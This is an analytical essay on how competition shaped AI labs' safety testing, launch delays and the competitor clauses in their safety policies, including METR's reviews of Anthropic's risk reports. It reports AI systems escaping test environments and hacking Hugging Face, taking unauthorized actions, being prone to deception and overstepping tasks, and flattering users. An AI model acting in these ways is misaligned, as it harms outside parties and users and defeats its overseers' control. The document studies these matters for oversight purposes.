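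The motive is easier to establish for Bard than for Bing. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employees told Bloomberg that the company had given ethics a lower priority to catch up. Google still took some precautions, including keeping the waiting list and labeling Bard an experiment.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the safety team had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and quoted one person as saying, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

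In September the Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-4o's safety testing took nine days, and that staff worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. Its sources said executives wanted to launch before Google's conference and draw attention away from it. Insiders describe both the shortcut and the motive more clearly in this case than in any other. The launch date is consistent with their account, though it would prove little by itself.

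OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Journal's sources also said a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its August system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "medium," the highest rating its rules permitted for release.

OpenAI did hold back one part of the product, a voice feature that could sing, laugh and be interrupted. It had demonstrated the feature in May but postponed it by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content, and released it to a small group of paying users at the end of July. A developer can therefore keep its launch date and still delay the riskier parts of a product.

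### Faster tests and late paperwork in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had days to assess its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons through problems in steps, which OpenAI released on April 16. People who tested GPT-4 had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

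OpenAI didn't dispute that testing took less time, but said that automated tests had made it more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, an outside tester, had three weeks to test o3, so not every tester was as rushed as those who spoke to the newspaper. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that someone has already designed, because a computer can repeat them overnight, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

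Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on March 25, 2025, and published its first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. By then anyone with a Gemini account could use the model. Google told TechCrunch that it had already run safety tests and had people attack the model to find weaknesses, and that it would publish the results when the model left its experimental phase. If so, Google delayed only the documentation, but outsiders still could not check the tests while many people were trying the model for the first time. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul to be open about safety testing. The same TechCrunch report linked Google's faster launches to keeping up with the industry, but no evidence shows that a rival caused the delay in documentation.

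### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT agree with almost anything. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The company then published an unusually detailed account of its mistake. The new version had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it had seemed to like it. But some expert testers had warned that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the good results. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." The sycophancy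 came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

Of these cases, this one has the strongest evidence that a company overruled a warning, because the company itself disclosed it. But the evidence that competition influenced the decision is among the weakest, since OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals. Competition for users could still have mattered indirectly. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering version had been more likely to come back the next day, and a company competing for users will value that result.

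OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the other measurements look good.

### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks. According to Qi, Altman moved resources away from planned products so OpenAI could respond faster. The products to be delayed included advertising and shopping tools, according to news reports about his memo. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than two weeks after the memo.

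The code red memo is strong evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities, but not that OpenAI cut a safety test. People who cite it as a case of haste are relying on the timing of GPT-5.2's release. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the extra resources had helped with GPT-5.2 but were not the reason it came out that week, and OpenAI published a system card with the model.

An earlier message, from October 2025, is closer to a safety decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen," according to employees who spoke to the New York Times. He wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. Nobody has shown which safeguards, if any, OpenAI loosened as a result.

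### The emails behind the Hugging Face break-in

In the best-documented case of haste from 2026, agents escaped a test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to messages seen by The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

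OpenAI has said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report, but that doesn't address what the executives wrote. Short of a public admission, there is little stronger evidence of a shortcut than emails in which managers put a launch date ahead of a specific warning. The emails are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because the executives cited the schedule, and a company can have a tight schedule for other reasons. They also don't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the break-in, although it might have.

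Other insiders have made broader complaints. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) describes a departing safety employee who said a culture of rapid development had raised the risk of failures. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), employees of frontier developers said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These complaints make the specific cases more believable, but they don't identify a test that someone cut short.

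### Holding back GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Two graduate students had already published their own replica of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. According to The Decoder, the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available by November.

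OpenAI lost little by delaying the full release of GPT-2, since it had no product to sell. Some critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI used the nine months to study how convincing the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was a good reason to release it.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a founder of Anthropic, told Congress that staged release could become a model for responsible behavior. A few developers held systems back. In 2020, Google declined to open its chatbot Meena to the public, citing safety and bias. But Salesforce had published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019, two months before OpenAI finished GPT-2's staged release.

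Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30 and had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January. Anthropic started selling access to Claude in March 2023, and said it did so because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

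The evidence for this restraint is mostly Anthropic's own account, given as it began selling the product. Anthropic did lose ground commercially, though, and didn't pass OpenAI in business customers until April 2026. It might have trailed anyway, since in 2022 it was a small company that could hardly have served 100 million people.

Rivals didn't follow Anthropic's example, and its work on Claude may have hurried them. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they worried another company would release a chatbot first. The Atlantic later reported that these leaders had heard rumors about Anthropic. If both reports are right, Anthropic gave up its head start and the race began anyway, because OpenAI knew about the model but couldn't count on Anthropic to keep holding it back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as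 Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) mentions five people who told Reuters about concerns employees had raised before the ChatGPT launch.

### Pauses and a cancelled launch in 2026

OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks while it built a new monitor. Most of that training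 had restarted by the time Anthropic told the public.

One company may have been following the other, but each also had its own incidents to deal with. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry traced the pauses to the open letter employees signed in July. It also observed that the companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave.

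OpenAI then confirmed on September 28 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deception and to overstepping its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

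This is better evidence of restraint than most because OpenAI had set a release date, dropped it, and named the tests the model had failed. The New York Times published its story about the ignored warnings the next day, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI had another motive. Suspicions about restraint should meet the same standard of evidence as other suspicions. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but thinks a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

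A delay is weak evidence of a developer's values if somebody else asked for it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer.

A developer that keeps a model internal gives up sales, but it may build its next model faster by using the unreleased one for research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic revealed it had no plans to release an internal model called "Model 2," which seemed more powerful than Mythos, but that it wasn't slowing development broadly. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

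### Anthropic's six-week training delay

The same spokesperson mentioned that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Amodei explained on November 30 that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

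He also described two delays separate from the six-week training delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, weren't yet good enough for them. It had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling these two delays "costly."

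The training delay had no immediate effect on sales because it didn't affect Anthropic's current products. It will hurt the company later if it delays the next model's release to customers by six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

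All of this rests on Anthropic's own account of its restraint. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company had gone public less than two weeks before. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Records of how Anthropic used its computers in November and December would settle the question.

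Some evidence points the other way. In early November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Suppose each new generation of models took six months last year and takes three now. A six-week delay, even a sincere one that required sacrifice, would stretch that to four and a half months, which is still faster than last year.

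It is too early to tell whether rivals will follow. OpenAI had already paused training for its own reasons, so a further pause there would be hard to attribute to Anthropic's influence.

### Comparing the cases of haste

The table grades the evidence separately for the shortcut and for the motive.

| Case | Safety step affected | Evidence of the shortcut | Evidence that rivals caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
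| Bing tests in India, 2022 | Joint board's review | Company confirmed it | Indirect |
| Bard, March 2023 | Reviewers' objections | Insiders and documents; Google disputes part | Insiders |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Time for testing | Insiders; OpenAI denies cutting corners | Insiders and timing |
| o3, April 2025 | Time for testing | Insiders; OpenAI defends shorter tests | Insiders |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Published documentation | Public dates | Mostly timing |
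| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts | Company admitted it | Indirect |
| Code red, December 2025 | None known | None | Memo, about priorities only |
| OpenAI's test monitoring, 2026 | Monitoring during tests | Emails and insiders | Schedule; no rival named |

No case has a company document or statement showing both that a safety decision changed and that competition was the reason. The companies' admissions concern what they did, and the evidence that rivals influenced them comes mainly from anonymous sources. Still, several groups of insiders, at different companies and in different years, described similar pressure to different newspapers. Competition very probably shortened some safety work, with GPT-4o the most convincing example, though nobody could prove it for every entry in the table.

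Developers seem to have kept the tests whose absence outsiders would notice. OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o, and Google says it tested Gemini before releasing it. They cut the time for repeating tests or writing up results, the number of people observing tests, or the attention given to colleagues' doubts. A published list of completed tests therefore may not show whether a launch was rushed.

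The known harm varied. The Bing chatbot upset people, but there is no record of lasting injury. The hasty testing in 2026 hurt outside companies before any release. It is harder to judge whether GPT-4o's shortened testing harmed users. In November 2025 the New York Times counted nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and alleged that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The tests that OpenAI compressed in May 2024 looked for risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, so a few more weeks of them might not have revealed a danger to vulnerable users.

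Early release taught developers things they hadn't learned from testing. Microsoft discovered how its Bing chatbot behaved in very long conversations. After the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that it hadn't fully recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Both lessons are useful, but neither required a large public launch. A few dozen testers chatting for two hours each would probably have seen Bing go wrong, and researchers at Anthropic had published tests for sycophancy in 2022.

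### The cases nobody hears about

People mostly learn that a launch was rushed if it goes wrong or if someone discloses it. Suppose developers rush 100 launches and 5 do visible harm. If the public hears about all 5 and about one in ten of the others, it knows of about 15 rushed launches, a third of which did harm. Someone who studied only those 15 would greatly overestimate how dangerous a rushed launch is and greatly underestimate how often developers rush.

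Three employees whom OpenAI fired in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whichever account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to contact reporters. OpenAI appears in the table more often than any other developer, which could mean that it rushes more, or that its staff talk more and reporters cover it more closely.

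Quiet delays are even harder to find. If a manager postpones an unannounced launch by three weeks to finish a test, the company misses no public deadline and there is no scandal to report. Most delays that become public are ones the developer chose to mention, often when it was asking for credit or for new laws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls Claude Mythos Preview the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release a developer delayed for fear of disrupting society. Developers may have delayed other models in the seven years between the two without disclosing it. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months.

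The number of known cases on each side is therefore a poor guide to how often competition overrides safety concerns. A better measure would require a record of every launch, including uneventful ones, with the original planned date, the testing planned, the testing done and the reason for any change. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, could keep this record without publishing trade secrets. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture such access, so they could start keeping a record for at least one company now.

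## What do developers' safety policies allow when a rival goes ahead?

Outsiders can compare a developer's decisions with its earlier promises even without a record of every launch. Most frontier developers have published a safety policy, which sets out how they assess severe risks and decide whether to train or release a model. Some of these policies contain a competitor clause, which makes a commitment depend on what rivals do. A developer is most likely to use such a clause just after a rival has released something dangerous, when the public may most want the developer to keep its commitments.

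### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left the higher levels largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

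Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It could loosen its rules in response to a rival only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise to pause, but Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause regardless of what ordinary competitors did therefore lasted 13 months.

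### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy as version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The policy now lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do and, separately, the measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

The lists nearly match for some dangers. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or use others at least as strong. The ASL-3 protections include misuse classifiers and rewards for people who find ways around them.

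For a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, Anthropic's plan for itself is much more modest than its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed thieves couldn't steal it and that even the company's own chief executive couldn't misuse it. But it says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic itself will fund ambitious security research, log its critical development work and have AI check the logs, test its models' alignment, and publish what it finds.

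Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable spy agencies, as "currently not possible."

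But a developer that can't build a safeguard can still pause, as the 2023 promise required. Anthropic therefore also needed to argue that pausing alone would do harm. It could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said it rejected that option because it would undermine the policy's intent.

Anthropic has replaced fixed lists of controls with a risk report, published every three to six months, in which it must argue that its models' benefits justify their risks. If it relies on the argument that a model adds little to dangers rivals have already created, and the industry-wide risk is high, its safety policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must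 approve the risk report. This comes close to giving the trust a veto, which it doesn't have over ordinary launches, but the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the definition of automated AI research. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, lists version 3.4 as the latest.

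### The three competitor clauses

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments about competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. It would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, more computing power and better algorithms each normally triple a model's effective scale in a year, which together increase it by a factor of 9. At double the speed, it would grow by a factor of 81 in a year.

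Under one clause of Anthropic's safety policy, if the company has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and its lead shrinks while it waits. If the company is three months ahead and the safety work takes five, the clause requires a delay of only about three months unless rivals slow down too. It doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the last two months of work.

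Another clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. If even one of these competitors is careless, this duty doesn't apply.

The remaining clause applies when a competitor has a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it. The clause covers any model, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything in the meantime. It would probably spread low-cost improvements, such as a better filter for weapons questions, but do little to spread expensive ones.

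Anthropic judges all three triggers itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on the company's risk assessments, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information about its competitors and will have to use its best judgment. Both clauses that require a delay take effect only when the evidence is clear or strong, so Anthropic has no duty to wait when it is in doubt about a rival. The policy could instead have required Anthropic to wait unless it had strong evidence that a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

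Neither of those clauses covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. In April 2026, version 3.1 added a statement that the commitments don't rule out caution in other circumstances. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when no clause applies. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to wait, but also to go ahead before a test is finished. The six-week training delay it announced in November appears to be a voluntary decision to wait.

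The definition of "highly capable" began to matter in practice on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic says it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It also told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A day earlier, the company had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not seem to meet it. The two statements are compatible, and the clause on a clear lead also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. But to trigger that clause, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei has said the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

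### One scenario under five policies

Suppose a developer has a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and its safeguards need three more months of work. A rival then releases an equally capable model with safeguards that people get around within a day. The first developer's safety policy determines whether it must still finish its safeguards before release.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm what the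 rival has done. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

Keeping stronger safeguards than a rival is easy if the rival has almost none. The limit on overall risk matters more, but OpenAI's leaders apply it themselves, with advice from an internal safety group. The public announcement may be the most useful condition, because a company that has to announce it is lowering its safeguards will probably think harder about whether it needs to.

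Google DeepMind was less specific than OpenAI in the 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework, and did not list conditions it would have to meet before relaxing a measure. It argued that some measures benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. This argument is convincing for protection against theft, because securing Google's model does little good if a thief can steal an equally capable one elsewhere, but it is less convincing for tests of whether Google's own model will behave safely.

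A definition in Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, could make Meta's promise to stop development depend on rivals' models. Meta promised to stop if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't "uniquely enable" it. But Meta also promised not to release a model that gives attackers significant help without uniquely enabling an attack, so it might still have to withhold the model.

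In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits, such as requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A rival's release doesn't affect such a score, so xAI's promise is the firmest of the five when a rival goes ahead. But a firm limit helps outsiders only if they can see the results, and xAI had released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, about six weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it.

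| Policy | Must the developer finish the three months of work? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No, though it plans to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, unless it meets the conditions for lowering its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Unclear, since it may take other developers' conduct into account |
| Meta, February 2025 | Probably, unless the rival's model also changes how Meta rates the help its own model gives |
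| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, if the unfinished safeguards leave the model over a numerical limit |

The law adds little to these promises. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The developers write the frameworks themselves, so they can include a competitor clause and use it lawfully. Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

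### Would a lone pause help the least careful?

Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that the public faces the combined risk from every developer's models, so a careful company that paused alone could lose its influence and let the least careful developers set the pace. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Amodei also rejects a halt to AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

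The argument depends heavily on how rivals would respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer's pause lowers the chance that its own models cause a catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. If its rivals carry on, its loss of influence raises the risk from their models by 0.8 points, so the pause does more harm than good. If they pause too, the risk from their models falls by 1 point. The developer should then pause if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the others will follow. If the pause lowered its own risk by only 0.1 points, that chance would have to be above about 39%.

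Rivals have followed Anthropic when doing so required fairly little sacrifice. Within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added classifiers to block help with biological weapons. But nobody copied Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude, which was a much bigger sacrifice. Anthropic was a small company then, and a pause by a market leader might have more influence, especially if the leader published the test results that led to the pause.

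A company can also pause for a limited time and resume if nobody follows. It risks losing a few weeks or months of progress rather than its place at the frontier. The case against pausing alone is strongest when the pause has no end date. The 2023 promise could have required such a pause if the necessary safeguards proved impossible to build.

A developer that pauses may also regain its lead later. Anthropic fell well behind OpenAI after ChatGPT came out and later overtook it in business customers, though that took more than three years. A developer loses less ground by delaying only a release than by stopping training, since it can still use the model for research. Even a developer that never regained its lead would keep some influence. Amodei writes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

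The public gains from a careful company's lead only if the company uses it to make AI safer. Anthropic has some evidence that it does. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company completed a system for finding ways around its own biological-weapons classifiers. The system was meant to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic graded the result itself. It was also using its position to go faster, since METR found that its pace of development had doubled in a year. If the leader speeds up the whole field, its safety work will partly be reducing danger that it helped to create.

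The argument also works better for some risks than for others. An attacker who can already get help from a rival's unsafe model gains little from a second one. But each developer that risks losing control of an AI agent during testing adds to the danger, even if its rivals already take the same risk. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor reason for a developer to weaken its internal monitoring. Anthropic's clauses don't distinguish between these two kinds of risk, and OpenAI's exception covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons.

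### Broken trust and self-judged triggers

Critics of the rewrite object that people acted on the original promise. Researchers could reasonably have joined Anthropic, and officials could have trusted it more than its rivals, because it had said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. The promise was easy to keep while models were weak. It would have mattered most when stopping became hard, and Anthropic withdrew it before its models reached the levels at which that was likely.

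Anthropic replies that it chose to acknowledge the problem openly before reaching those levels, rather than keep a promise on terms that made it meaningless. That is better than quietly breaking the rule, and careful readers could have learned from the 2024 footnote that rivals' conduct might count. The pauses and delays Anthropic announced in 2026 show that it can still stop some work without a formal duty. But those decisions don't replace the promise for people who relied on it, because they can't know in advance when Anthropic will choose to wait.

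In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" that sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things and sometimes does deeply disappointing ones. He thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. Someone who agrees might prefer Anthropic to its rivals without trusting it to decide when its own commitments apply.

The policy's history gives some grounds for that distrust. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, version 2.2 removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect later that month. It argued that a few rogue employees would add little to a danger that came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model. That may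 be right, but a company that changes a standard days before having to meet it will look as if it is fitting the rule to what it has already built.

Anthropic similarly revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, 2026, a week before the date on which its next risk report would assess its models. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize." This explanation is plausible, since nobody had needed to measure such a thing before. Critics can still reasonably ask for a waiting period between changing a rule and making the next decision under it. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could drop a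 clause about competitors on the day of a launch.

There are also signs that Anthropic doesn't always judge in its own favor. In November it declared that it had met the threshold because of what it expected, which put it in a demanding category before its current models clearly belonged there. Any risk report that covers a highly capable model and withholds important information now needs a full outside review. However, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. If Anthropic wanted to warn the rest of the industry, it could have publicized the decision more widely than in an amended share prospectus.

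Even a commitment with no competitor clause can fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its risk report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers are among the protections it plans to maintain regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but during those months neither it nor its readers could have known that the policy was not working as written.

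Anthropic's main answer to complaints that it judges itself is to let others check its work. It shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations anonymously. It has also given METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious people.

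### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports before it received that access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Their opinions are relevant evidence, but they were judging their employer's products, and 16 people are a small sample for such an important question.

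Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much longer case. On misalignment, it argues that the models probably can't hide strong abilities, that they are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their aims, and that Anthropic would probably catch most dangerous behavior before it did lasting damage. Anthropic rated the risk "low," up from "very low" in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on that argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, with Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training playing a much smaller part. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal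 a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is a serious criticism even though METR agreed with the conclusion. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer can rely heavily on its models' limited abilities at first but should offer stronger evidence as the danger grows. If the conclusion in July rested mainly on those limits, Anthropic will need much better monitoring and alignment tests as its models improve. It released new versions in September and November, so METR's agreement is based on older models and shouldn't be taken as reassurance about the current ones.

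The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an arrangement that predated METR's employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. That makes their criticism more credible, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a launch.

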